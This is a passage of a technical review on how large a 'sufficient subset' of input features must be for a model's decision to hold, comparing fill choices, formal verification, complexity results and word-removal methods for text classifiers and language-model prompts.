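The weighted sum with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 5 needed between zero and three features, depending on the constant fill. Suppose instead that each removed feature becomes −1 or 1 with equal probability. A removed feature that becomes 1 leaves the score unchanged, while one that becomes −1 lowers it by twice its weight. The full input scores 8, so the decision holds if the score drops by no more than 3. Changing feature 4 to −1 lowers the score by only 2, but changing any other feature lowers it by at least 4. The decision therefore holds exactly when every removed feature among the first three becomes 1.

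| Features kept | Probability that the decision holds |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% |

The smallest subset has one feature at 25 per cent certainty, two at 50 per cent and three at 90 per cent. It still has three features if the decision must hold for every fill.

Averaging sizes over random fills gives a different answer. If we find the smallest sufficient subset for each of the 16 fills, the average size is 1.5, but no single subset of one or two features is sufficient for more than half of the fills.

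### Why every fill needs at least as many features

For a fixed model, input, decision rule and domain of fills, the smallest subset that is sufficient for every fill is at least as large as the smallest subset that is sufficient for one given fill in the domain. This is because a subset that is sufficient for every fill is also sufficient for the given one. The same argument covers sampled fills if all the samples lie in the domain, because a decision that holds for every fill holds with probability 1. Widening the domain can't shrink the smallest subset that is sufficient for every fill, since it only adds fills for which the subset must be sufficient.

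Using one fill can require a larger or smaller sufficient subset than using sampled fills. In the four-feature example, the subset needs three features with a fill of −1, one with a fill of 0.5, and two with sampled fills at 50 per cent certainty.

For a weighted sum, the worst fill always uses the lowest allowed value where the weight is positive and the highest where it is negative. The smallest subset that is sufficient under every fill is therefore the same size as the smallest that is sufficient under that one. In other models, it can be larger than the smallest sufficient subset for any single fill. Suppose a rule answers yes when two on-off features are equal, and the input has both on. If the fill is off for both, nothing needs to be kept, because the two are still equal. If the fill is off for only one, keeping that one is enough. Keeping at most one feature is therefore enough for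 any single fill, but both must be kept to guarantee a yes under all four.

The proof compares the true smallest sizes. It doesn't apply if the fill lies outside the domain, if the models or decision rules differ, or if a search returns subsets larger than necessary. Average sizes can also be in the wrong order if they are computed over different inputs.

The every-fill standard also makes searching easier in one respect. If the domain includes the original values, adding a feature to a sufficient subset can't make it insufficient, because fixing one more feature only removes some of the fills that have to be checked. The "great, not bad" problem therefore can't occur, and a single pass that tries to remove each feature once ends at a subset-minimal set. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes this as the usual algorithm.

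### Sufficient subset training

Bassan, Eliav and Gur train networks to report a sufficient subset along with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network has a second output that gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, each input passes through the network twice, first intact and then with the features outside the subset replaced. The training minimises

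prediction error + λ × (error on the masked input) + ξ × (sum of the feature scores)

The error on the masked input measures how far the second prediction is from the class the network first chose. The last term keeps the subset small. They set λ to 1 and searched for a suitable ξ.

The replacement values depend on the standard. For one fill, they are constant. For sampled fills, they are random. For every fill, an adversarial attack searches for the changes that do most damage to the prediction, altering each removed pixel by no more than ε. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.12, the results were:

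| Replacement values | Average size | Pixels | Subsets that pass the same test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23.69% | 186 | 96.52% | −1.26 points |
| Random | 0.65% | 5 | 99.11% | +0.36 points |
| Adversarial, within 0.12 | 1.42% | 11 | 99.28% | +0.15 points |

The subsets for a single fill of zero are about 17 times as large as those for the adversarial fills. This is consistent with the proof, because each row describes a separately trained network. Zero also lies outside the domain of the attack, which can change a pixel by only 0.12 and so can't turn a white stroke black.

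Bassan and colleagues think a fixed fill pushes the network further towards out-of-distribution inputs than the other two kinds do. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation for the adversarial figure is that a digit is still plainly visible when each pixel has changed by at most 0.12. The network isn't relying on 11 pixels alone to recognise it. If no change of that size altered a network's decision, its smallest sufficient subset would be empty. A size measured over a narrow domain reflects how easily small changes alter the decision, and it greatly underestimates how much of the picture the network needs.

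The figure of five pixels for random values also needs caution. In the paper's own comparison with ordinary networks, 91 per cent of Carter and colleagues' subsets, which averaged about 18 pixels, survived the same random replacement. That would be expected if the random values stayed close to the original ones, but surprising if they ranged from black to white, because an ordinary network usually gives nearly all such noisy images the same few classes. If the values did cover the full range, mask leakage becomes a concern, because one network both chooses the pixels and interprets them. A pure black or white pixel stands out from random greys, so its position could encode the digit, as in L2X.

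The sizes also depend on ξ, the setting that trades small subsets against reliable ones. When Bassan and colleagues reduced it towards zero in the zero-fill version, the average size approached 50 per cent. They attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which selects about half of the pixels at random before training and continues to do so if nothing lowers the scores.

On text, as intuition suggests, the subsets were smaller when BERT's MASK token replaced the removed words than when random words did. They averaged 29 per cent of the text with MASK tokens and 50 per cent with random words for IMDB film reviews, and 39 and 54 per cent for SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. Random words probably require larger subsets because they can carry sentiment of their own. In one negative review, the subset for MASK tokens included words such as "don't" and "off",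 while the subset for random words included longer phrases such as "wandering off the tv". However, 50 and 54 per cent are suspiciously close to the share that an untrained selection would keep, so some of those words may be unnecessary.

Training has the same drawback as the retraining schemes, since the sizes describe a new network that has learned to have small sufficient subsets. On ImageNet, the adversarial version was also 4.7 points less accurate than an ordinary network. Its subsets averaged 0.46 per cent of the picture, but that average is too small because it includes the roughly one in five subsets that failed the test used in training.

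In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) applied the version with sampled fills to networks that predict the next step in loan applications and support tickets. Accuracy did not fall, and the subsets were sufficient much more often than those from Anchors, a 2018 method that tests candidate subsets with random replacements.

### Subsets that fail when the fill changes

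*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* also tests subsets from three earlier methods on MNIST networks trained in the usual way. "Gradient search" is Fong and Vedaldi's method. The last three columns give the share of subsets that were still sufficient under each kind of replacement.

| Method | Average size | Adversarial, within 0.12 | Random | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Input Subsets | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
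| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

Only 46 per cent of the subsets from Carter and colleagues' procedure stayed sufficient when the masked pixels were set to zero. The procedure guarantees sufficiency under its own fill, so the search must have used a different one. Gradient search produced larger subsets, which kept 40 per cent of the picture, but five out of six failed the same test. A subset size measured with one fill can therefore be much too small for another, and adding more pixels doesn't necessarily help if the search chose them using the first fill.

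The high scores in the adversarial column are weaker evidence than they look, because a subset can survive an attack and still be insufficient. On ImageNet, 77 per cent of the subsets from Carter and colleagues' procedure survived the attack on an ordinary ResNet50. These subsets averaged 0.15 per cent of the picture, so the attack could alter almost every pixel by up to 0.12, or about 31 of 255 brightness levels. Changes of a few levels are usually enough to fool such a network, so the attack was probably weak and a stronger one would have rejected many more subsets.

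Random tests can miss failures in the same way. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) took Anchors subsets for 100 MNIST digits and 100 German traffic signs from GTSRB, and pasted each onto other images from the same dataset. With 10 backgrounds per subset, 85 per cent of the digit subsets and 72 per cent of the sign subsets kept their predicted class on every background. With 1,000 backgrounds, only 37 and 15 per cent did. On one new background, the model classified a subset of a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence.

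A subset that fails on one background in 1,000 may still meet the sampled standard at 99 per cent certainty. Such a subset seems good enough for describing what a network usually relies on, but not for guaranteeing how a safety system will behave.

### How hard the smallest subset is to find

Bassan and colleagues prove how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient subset with at most k features exists for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs.

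| Standard | Checking one given subset | Finding whether a subset of size k exists |
|---|---|---|
| One fill | One run of the network | NP-complete |
| Sampled fills | Calculating the share of fills that keep the class | NP^PP-hard |
| Every fill | Proving that no fill changes the class | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. With one fill, checking a proposed subset takes a single run of the model, but no known method always finds one quickly. With every fill, even the check is hard, because it has to establish that no possible fill changes the decision. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "does a subset exist such that all fills keep the decision?", and most researchers believe it contains problems harder than any in NP.

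For sampled fills, the check requires an exact probability, which can mean counting an enormous number of fills. PP is a class of problems that involve this kind of counting, and NP^PP adds a search for the right subset. In practice an estimate is often enough, and 1,000 random fills estimate the probability to within about three percentage points.

For one fill or sampled fills, even finding a subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard, where n is the number of features and ε is any small positive number. The whole input is at most n times larger than the smallest subset, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee from a fast method. When the subset must be sufficient under every possible fill, finding one within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. These results apply to worst-case networks, and a simple search may come close to the minimum on ordinary ones.

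### Sizes from formal verification

A neural network verifier is a program that can prove that no input in a given range changes a network's decision. VeriX uses one to find subsets that are sufficient for every fill within ε of the original values. It goes through the pixels from least to most sensitive and uses the verifier to check whether the class stays the same when the current pixel varies along with all those already released. If the verifier proves that it does, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the subset.

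The average subset sizes, in pixels, depended on the search order and the verifier. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, while an incomplete one is faster but sometimes can't decide, and then the pixel has to stay in the subset.

| Verifier and order | MNIST, ε = 5% | GTSRB, ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, least sensitive first | 180.6 | 357.0 |
| Complete, random order | 294.2 | 383.5 |
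| Incomplete, least sensitive first | 330.8 | 385.2 |
| Incomplete, random order | 467.4 | 400.2 |

On MNIST, the largest average is more than two and a half times the smallest, although all of these subsets meet the same definition.

ε matters even more. For one handwritten 0, every pixel could vary by 1 per cent without changing the class, so the subset was empty. At 5 per cent, some pixels had to stay fixed, and at 100 per cent many more did. A verified size means little without its ε. The 180.6 pixels are 23 per cent of an MNIST image, but they aren't enough to identify a digit by themselves, because the proof allows the other pixels to change by only 5 per cent.

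VeriX needed 23 per cent of the image at an ε of 5 per cent, while sufficient subset training reported 1.4 per cent at 12 per cent. Widening the range for a single network couldn't make the smallest subset smaller, but these were different networks, and one of them had been trained to withstand such changes. The checking methods also differ. VeriX tends to give sizes that are too large because it keeps any pixel whose release it can't prove safe, whereas an attack tends to give sizes that are too small because it accepts any subset for which it finds no failure.

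Verified subsets include some pixels that a black fill would always miss. In an image of a 2, VeriX kept part of the black background because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later calculated how far the predicted class's score could fall when each pixel varied within ε, and released the pixels with the least effect first. This made the subsets up to 38 per cent smaller on GTSRB. Testing pixels in batches reduced computation time by up to 90 per cent on MNIST.

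They also found that subset size helps to detect wrong predictions and out-of-distribution inputs. This fits the definition, since an input close to a decision boundary should need more of its pixels fixed. The mixed results for misclassified photographs came from subsets computed with a single fill, whose size measures a different property.

Neither version of VeriX guarantees the smallest possible subset. For general networks, that can require a number of verifier runs that grows exponentially with the number of features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) avoids this by restricting the kind of network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

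f(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n)

For each feature, one can find the largest drop d_i that any allowed value could cause. If the model answers yes when f(x) is at least zero, a subset is sufficient exactly when

f(x) − Σ_{i not in S} d_i ≥ 0

The smallest subset keeps the features with the largest drops. In the four-feature example, where the threshold is 5 and removed values lie between −1 and 1, the drops are 6, 4, 4 and 2, and the score can fall by at most 3 without going below the threshold. Only feature 4 can be removed, which again leaves three features. Once the method has sorted the features by their drops, the number of verifier runs it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

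People usually interpret such a model by sampling values of each feature and plotting the output of its small network. The paper uses a dataset of credit applications to show how this can mislead. One feature may appear to guarantee a positive decision on its own, although small changes in two others can reverse the decision. Samples can also miss a narrow dip in a feature's curve. In both cases, the sufficient subset would look smaller than it is.

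### Excluding impossible inputs

Requiring the decision to hold for every fill can also make a subset too large, because many combinations of values never occur. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), Gorji and Rubin require the decision to hold only for inputs that satisfy known constraints. The rule from the earlier example outputs yes when two on-off features are equal. If feature 1 can be on only when feature 2 is on, then keeping feature 1 is enough for the input with both on, because feature 2 must then be on too. In the extreme case, one feature implies all the others, and a subset of n features shrinks to one.

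Constraints can never make the smallest subset larger, since they only remove fills from the domain.

Gorji and Rubin also trained a decision tree to predict recovery from head injuries. For one patient, the path through the tree had five conditions, but four were enough to guarantee the prediction. Once they added the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one age group, three conditions were enough, because the patient's own age group could replace two statements about groups the patient was not in.

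The length of an explanation depends on how the method treats impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin ignore them, which gives the shortest explanations. Treating them all as negative cases, which also seems natural, produced an explanation for the same patient that listed every variable, because changing any one variable alone would create an impossible patient.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted constraints automatically from training data. One such rule is that if a person's relationship is "husband", the person's status is "married". They compared average smallest sizes, in features, without and with these rules for decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values:

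| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |

The reductions range from about 10 to 60 per cent. The rules also changed how reliable other explanation methods appeared. For binarised networks, the share of Anchors explanations that were truly sufficient rose from 6.6 to 70.1 per cent, because many of the apparent failures had depended on inputs describing people who couldn't exist.

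Rules from a finite dataset may exclude inputs that are rare but possible, which would make the subsets too small. Individual rules were over 99 per cent accurate on new data, but each dataset produced about 2,000 rules on average, so a fair number of real inputs could break at least one.

A shorter explanation can also be less informative about the model. Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers yes when at least two of three features are on. The input has a and b on and c off, and without constraints the only minimal subset is {a, b}. If a and b must both be on whenever c is off, the subset {c} is also sufficient, although c being off counts against a yes. Gorji and Rubin found a similar case with a classifier that predicts whether X has won at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Given the rules of play, one sufficient subset for a winning board contained none of the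 winning Xs, only three empty squares and a square with an O. As with the husky and the snow, the size of the subset depends on what the kept features imply about the others as well as on what the model uses.

### Using a detector to choose the fills

No list of rules can describe which images are realistic. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study an alternative in which a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, decides which fills count. A subset S is sufficient if, for every fill z,

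detector accepts the masked input → classifier gives the original class

Suppose a classifier distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Without a detector, a subset of a 0's pixels is sufficient only if the classifier keeps its prediction even when the fill contains parts of other digits or cats. A detector limits this requirement to fills that produce a plausible 0 or 1.

Amir and colleagues prove that the detector can make finding the smallest every-fill subset much harder. For a weighted sum of on-off features with a threshold, the problem is easy without a detector but Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the detector is a neural network. For free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, it goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The explanation depends on the detector's behaviour as well as the classifier's, and the detector is the more complicated model. If the classifier is also a neural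 network, the problem is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete without a detector, and adding one doesn't move it to a harder class.

The measured size also depends on the detector's errors. A detector that accepts unrealistic images makes the subset too large, because the classifier's decision has to stay the same even for fills that should have been excluded. The subset is too small if the detector rejects realistic images. If it rejected every image that the classifier assigns to another class, the empty set would be sufficient for every picture.

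## Removing words from text and from language model prompts

Most language models accept inputs of any length, so one can delete a word without replacing it. But the remaining text may mean something else. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and a classifier has no sign that a word is missing. Other removal methods mark the gap, but the marker can also affect the model's output.

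### Five ways to remove a word

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer receives an embedding and a position for each token. The common ways of removing a word change different parts of this process:

| Method | What replaces the word | Positions of later words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Each moves forward by one |
| MASK or unknown token | A special symbol | Unchanged |
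| Attention masking | Nothing, because the other tokens can't draw on it | Unchanged |
| Zero embedding | A row of zeros, which the other tokens still draw on | Unchanged |
| Sampled replacement | Another word, usually one that a language model considers likely there | Unchanged |

Hase and colleagues compared all five methods on BERT and a closely related model, RoBERTa, both trained in the usual way. They used two tasks, SNLI and SST-2, and in the latter the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. They removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens with each method and measured accuracy, which was highest with attention masking and the MASK token. On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower with deletion than with attention masking, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with MASK tokens.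 Accuracy with sampled replacements was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

The poor result for sampled replacements is surprising, because no method could be more accurate than averaging over likely replacements if the generator and classifier were perfect. This averaging is the textual equivalent of inpainting. But real generators have to fill in up to 80 per cent of a sentence from the few words left, and many of the resulting texts were probably incoherent or contained emotional words that the generator had added.

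When words are chosen at random, lower accuracy means that more of the text must stay for the model to give its original answer. A careful search, however, may exploit the model's misreadings, as it can with images. The nearest comparison of actual sizes comes from sufficient subset training, where subsets were smaller with MASK tokens than with random words, but the networks were trained separately.

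### Questions reduced to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word of a text as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They estimated a word's importance from the gradient, which takes one pass through the model instead of one per word. To find the shortest result, they followed up to five deletion paths at once.

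Each of their three tasks has an input in two parts, and they shortened only one: the question about a paragraph in SQuAD, the question about a photograph in VQA, and the second of the two sentences in SNLI. The models were among the better ones of 2017 and were not transformers. In one SQuAD example, they shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

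People could no longer answer most of the shortened questions. Their score fell from 81 to 32 per cent on SQuAD and from 76 to 41 per cent on VQA. Given a choice between a shortened SQuAD question and the same number of random words from the original, they preferred the shortened question only 54 per cent of the time.

The word "did" is sufficient only together with the whole paragraph, which is about Astor's investment and what Tesla did with it. The paragraph is short and contains few plausible answers, so the model may pick the most prominent one. The measured size of one word therefore shows how little of the question the model needed, but doesn't measure how much of the paragraph it needed.

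Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence and trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs. The new objective was to maximise

Σ log f(correct answer | full input) + λ × Σ H(shortened input)

Here H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. They made the shortened inputs by applying input reduction to the training data. Accuracy on full inputs changed by at most 0.6 points, but the texts that remained after reduction became longer:

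| Dataset | Average length before the extra training | Average length after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 words | 4.97 words | 119% |
| SNLI | 1.50 words | 2.20 words | 47% |
| VQA | 2.30 words | 2.87 words | 25% |

The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on shortened SQuAD questions rose from 32 to 52 per cent. The model's overconfidence about fragments had therefore made the shortened SQuAD questions less than half as long as they were now.

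Extra training on inputs randomly shortened to the same lengths did not lead the search to find longer subsets. Random deletion probably produces few of the odd fragments that a search finds. Temperature scaling wouldn't help either, because it never changes the model's top answer.

When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing among three classes. The pixel subsets from CIFAR-10 transferred much less well. SNLI is known to contain word patterns that reveal the answer without the first sentence, and both SNLI models may have learned them. The models may also respond similarly to very short sentences, which result from deleting words but not from replacing them with a MASK token.

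*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the Sufficient Input Subsets procedure to programming tasks, such as finding code that matches a description. BERT kept more than 90 per cent of its performance with 80 per cent of the text masked. But the models had first been trained on the masked or selected text, so these results describe retrained models, and the selected text could have leaked the answer, as selected pixels can. Masking whole words instead of pieces of words reduced the effect, probably because a surviving piece often reveals the rest of the word.

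### Training on text with gaps

Hase and colleagues call explanations built on unfamiliar inputs "socially misaligned", because they partly reflect the random starting weights and the designers' choices instead of the training data. To correct this, they also train the model on a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The choice of removal method then made almost no difference, although attention masking was still 2.2 points better than zero embeddings with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

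To see how this affects explanations, they searched for the best subsets at the same four sizes and recorded how much the model's confidence fell when it was given only the subset. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for their best search method. A negative number means the model was more confident with the subset than with the full text.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked text |
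|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −10.2 | −9.8 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −20.8 | −20.3 |

On SNLI, small subsets that preserved the model's confidence became much harder to find, so sufficient subsets should be larger after the training. Results on the other four datasets changed little. Their inputs consist of a longer document and a question or claim, which always stayed in place. Five per cent of a document can be a complete sentence containing evidence, but only a word or two of an SNLI example.

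The negative numbers show that a search can still leave out evidence against the prediction, even when the model was trained on masked text. On Evidence Inference, the trained model was still 20 points more confident in its answer when it saw only selected parts of the report than when it saw the whole report.

The search method also made a large difference. For the ordinary model on SNLI, keeping the words that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by 20 points, while keeping the words found by the best search did not lower it at all. That search starts from ten random subsets, changes each one slightly and keeps the changes that help. Even random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons when both used the same number of model runs. Sizes based on a LIME ranking are therefore likely to be too large.

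Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, measured how training on incomplete text changes the size of rationales, which they define as the smallest sets of earlier words from which a model still predicts the same next word. They studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word of a text. Their search adds words instead of removing them as backward selection does. It starts with only the last word before the prediction, repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of the original prediction, and stops as soon as that prediction is the most probable.

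GPT-2 had never been trained on text with gaps. When "the" was the only visible word and stood anywhere but at the beginning, the model's top prediction for the next word was "the" again. With the second of two words missing, the third word should have the probability

p(third | first) = Σ_k f(third | first, k) × f(k | first)

where k runs over every possible second word. With many gaps, this sum is far too long to compute. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further, on full contexts half of the time and on random subsets of the context otherwise. They chose the size of each subset first and then the words. If they had made every subset equally likely, 99 per cent of the subsets of a 1,024-token text would have contained between 464 and 560 tokens, and the chance of one with fewer than ten would have been below 10^−284. The random masks used for EVAL-X have the same weakness.

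They tested the model on 175 short passages. One mentions a flight to Japan, continues with an irrelevant sentence about a dream and ends with "I was staying in the capital", so that the next word should be "Tokyo". The table gives the average number of tokens needed when different methods decide which to add first:

| Order in which tokens are added | Original GPT-2 | After training with gaps | Change |
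|---|---|---|---|
| Their search | 13.1 | 7.1 | −46% |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 19.5 | 14.5 | −26% |
| Attention in the last layer | 20.1 | 16.7 | −17% |
| Size of the gradient | 24.8 | 22.5 | −9% |
| Integrated gradients | 34.9 | 28.1 | −19% |

Every method needed fewer tokens after the training. The share of rationales from their search that contained nothing from the irrelevant sentence rose from 30 to 43 per cent. For 40 passages with very short rationales, they could compute the true minimum by trying all subsets. On average, their search needed 1.2 times as many tokens as the minimum, and integrated gradients needed 5.2 times as many.

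Training thus nearly halved the subset sizes for GPT-2 but more than doubled them on SQuAD. The aims of the training differed: Vafa and colleagues trained their model to predict well from fragments, whereas Feng and colleagues trained theirs to give uncertain predictions. The number of possible answers probably matters too. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a nonsensical prediction caused by a gap is almost never the right one, and the search has to add more words to correct it. A classifier with three classes will often favour the original class by chance, and input reduction searches for the inputs where this happens. The unfamiliar gaps had made the subsets too large for GPT-2 and too small for SQuAD.

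*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes a similar training scheme for RoBERTa. Half of each training batch stays intact, and each text in the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, from none to all. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on full texts. When every token is masked, the model can only use the text's length, so it should do at least as well as a model that always predicts the most common class. Models trained with this scheme met that baseline, but models with ordinary fine-tuning fell below it, which is clear evidence that they process masked text incorrectly.

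If a model predicts the most common class when given no words, the empty subset is sufficient for every input it assigns to that class, unless sufficiency also requires meeting a confidence threshold above the class's share of the data.

Familiar masks didn't prevent selection effects here either. On SST-2, a search for the most damaging order of word removal lowered accuracy below what it was with all words masked. The search could do this by removing the words that supported the correct class and leaving those that opposed it.

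The scheme relies on the MASK token, which RoBERTa was originally trained with. Models such as GPT have no such token, so the paper suggests adding one through further training, or telling an instruction-following model that some of the text has been redacted.

### When several words carry the same evidence

In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", either "great" or "liked" is enough to recognise the sentiment. The smallest sufficient subset therefore has one word, but removing all the evidence means removing both. ROAR (remove and retrain) handles such cases badly because it ranks the words only once, so "liked" can keep a low rank even after the retrained model relies on it.

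Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore compute the ranking again at every step. Their Recursive ROAR masks the top-ranked tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, ranks the remaining tokens with the new model and masks the next tenth. They tested it on the artificial data with 16 features from the original ROAR paper, ranking the features by the weights of a linear model. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order exactly, while ordinary ROAR fell short of it. On Diabetes, a dataset of repetitive hospital records of about 2,200 tokens each, gradient rankings beat random removal only in the recursive test.

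Madsen and colleagues' method of repeatedly removing words and retraining the model measures how much text must be removed before no evidence remains, which can be far more than a sufficient subset contains. Repeating the Sufficient Input Subsets procedure is also used to find redundant evidence, but without retraining. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

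Madsen and colleagues replaced words with MASK tokens instead of deleting them, because deletion changes the text's length, which can be a clue to its class. But masking can still leak the class. Suppose the ranking identifies "bad" as a sign of a negative review. The test then masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, where it might occur in "not bad". A retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues suspect this kind of leakage on bAbI-3, a synthetic reasoning task, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when 60 per cent of the tokens were masked. They argue that leakage in their test can only make a ranking look worse than it is.

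### Higher scores for the same explanations

Two common scores for explanations of text depend on a model's confidence in its prediction when it is given only part of the text. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence given only the words the explanation selects with its confidence given the full text. Comprehensiveness compares its confidence with and without those words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that one can raise both scores without changing any explanation or any prediction on full texts.

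They added a second model that classifies each input as a full text, only the selected words, or the text with those words removed. This is easy because fragments look nothing like ordinary writing. The system sends full texts to the original classifier. It reports a confidence of 1 in the class being explained when the input is only the selected words, and 0 when those words are removed.

Each selection contained a tenth of the tokens in a film review. For selections based on attention weights, the added model raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 and the sum of the two scores, which can't exceed 1, from 0.07 to 0.80. For LIME, the sum rose from 0.37 to 0.82. Randomly selected words reached a sum of 0.77 with the added model, more than twice LIME's original sum. However, the paper prints identical results for random words on two datasets, so one set may be a copying error.

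The same trick would change measured subset sizes. If the added model detects that an input contains only a random tenth of a review and reports full confidence, that tenth is sufficient at any threshold, even though the system's output on complete reviews is unchanged. A model's behaviour on ordinary text therefore doesn't determine the size of its sufficient subsets. Ordinary classifiers presumably contain no such detector, but their training doesn't determine how they respond to fragments either. Hsia and colleagues also obtained optimal scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, with explanations that only encoded the label.

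### Prompts for large language models

Many large language models are available only through a text interface, so users can delete or replace words but can't block attention or set embeddings to zero.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, measured how much of a worked example six models need. The 1,749-character example shows how to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. They shortened it with delta debugging, a software testing method that cuts the text into chunks, tries keeping or deleting a single chunk, and moves to smaller chunks when neither works. The search stops when no single remaining piece can be deleted, so the result is 1-minimal if the model's answers are stable. A shortened example passes if the model gives the same formulas as with the full example on two test problems, and does so again on a second run.

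On average, the models needed 34.7 per cent of the characters. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one.

| Model | Share kept at temperature 0 | Share kept at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.6% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.2% | 21.6% |
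| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7% | 15.7% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The two largest models needed the least text, and a straight line fitted to the results gives a drop of 4.3 percentage points for every additional 10 billion parameters. Six models are a weak basis for predicting other sizes. The paper also concludes that a model's family matters more than its size, but its "family" variable has a separate value for each of the six models, so the analysis shows only that two runs of the same model resemble each other. All six are open models from 2024 and early 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

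Formulas and labels such as "P1" and "C1" remained more often than notes on how one request relates to the next. The models apparently needed the example mainly for its format, which is plausible because they could otherwise do the task.

These sizes may be somewhat too small, because the search accepts a shortened example after two successes. An example that works 70 per cent of the time passes both checks about half the time, and the search tries many candidates. At temperature 0.5, only three of the six final examples gave the original result in all ten further runs. There were also only two test problems, and words that don't matter for either may matter for a third.

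The shortest examples were often of little use to other models and seem to depend on the model that selected them. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens at temperature 0, but the other models reached less than 50 per cent accuracy with them. With Gemma's 90 tokens, the others reached 97 per cent accuracy. A shortened example produced usable output in 22 of 30 pairings with another model.

Alfageeh and colleagues only deleted text, so their figures don't show whether another removal method would give different sizes. Few studies appear to compare removal methods on current language models. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives some reason to expect a difference. In its tests, language models were substantially better at identifying what was missing from a document when a placeholder marked each gap. After a deletion, a model may therefore treat the shortened prompt as complete. With a placeholder,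 it might decline to answer, which would increase the measured size, or guess the missing content, which would reduce it.

Placeholders also distort the answers. Sridhar and colleagues replaced up to 90 per cent of the words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and gave the questions to Llama 3.1 8B. On one of the two question sets, fitting a separate correction for each share of replaced words reduced missingness bias more than fitting a single correction for all shares. The bias evidently changes with the amount of text removed, so it differs between steps of a search that gradually shortens a prompt.

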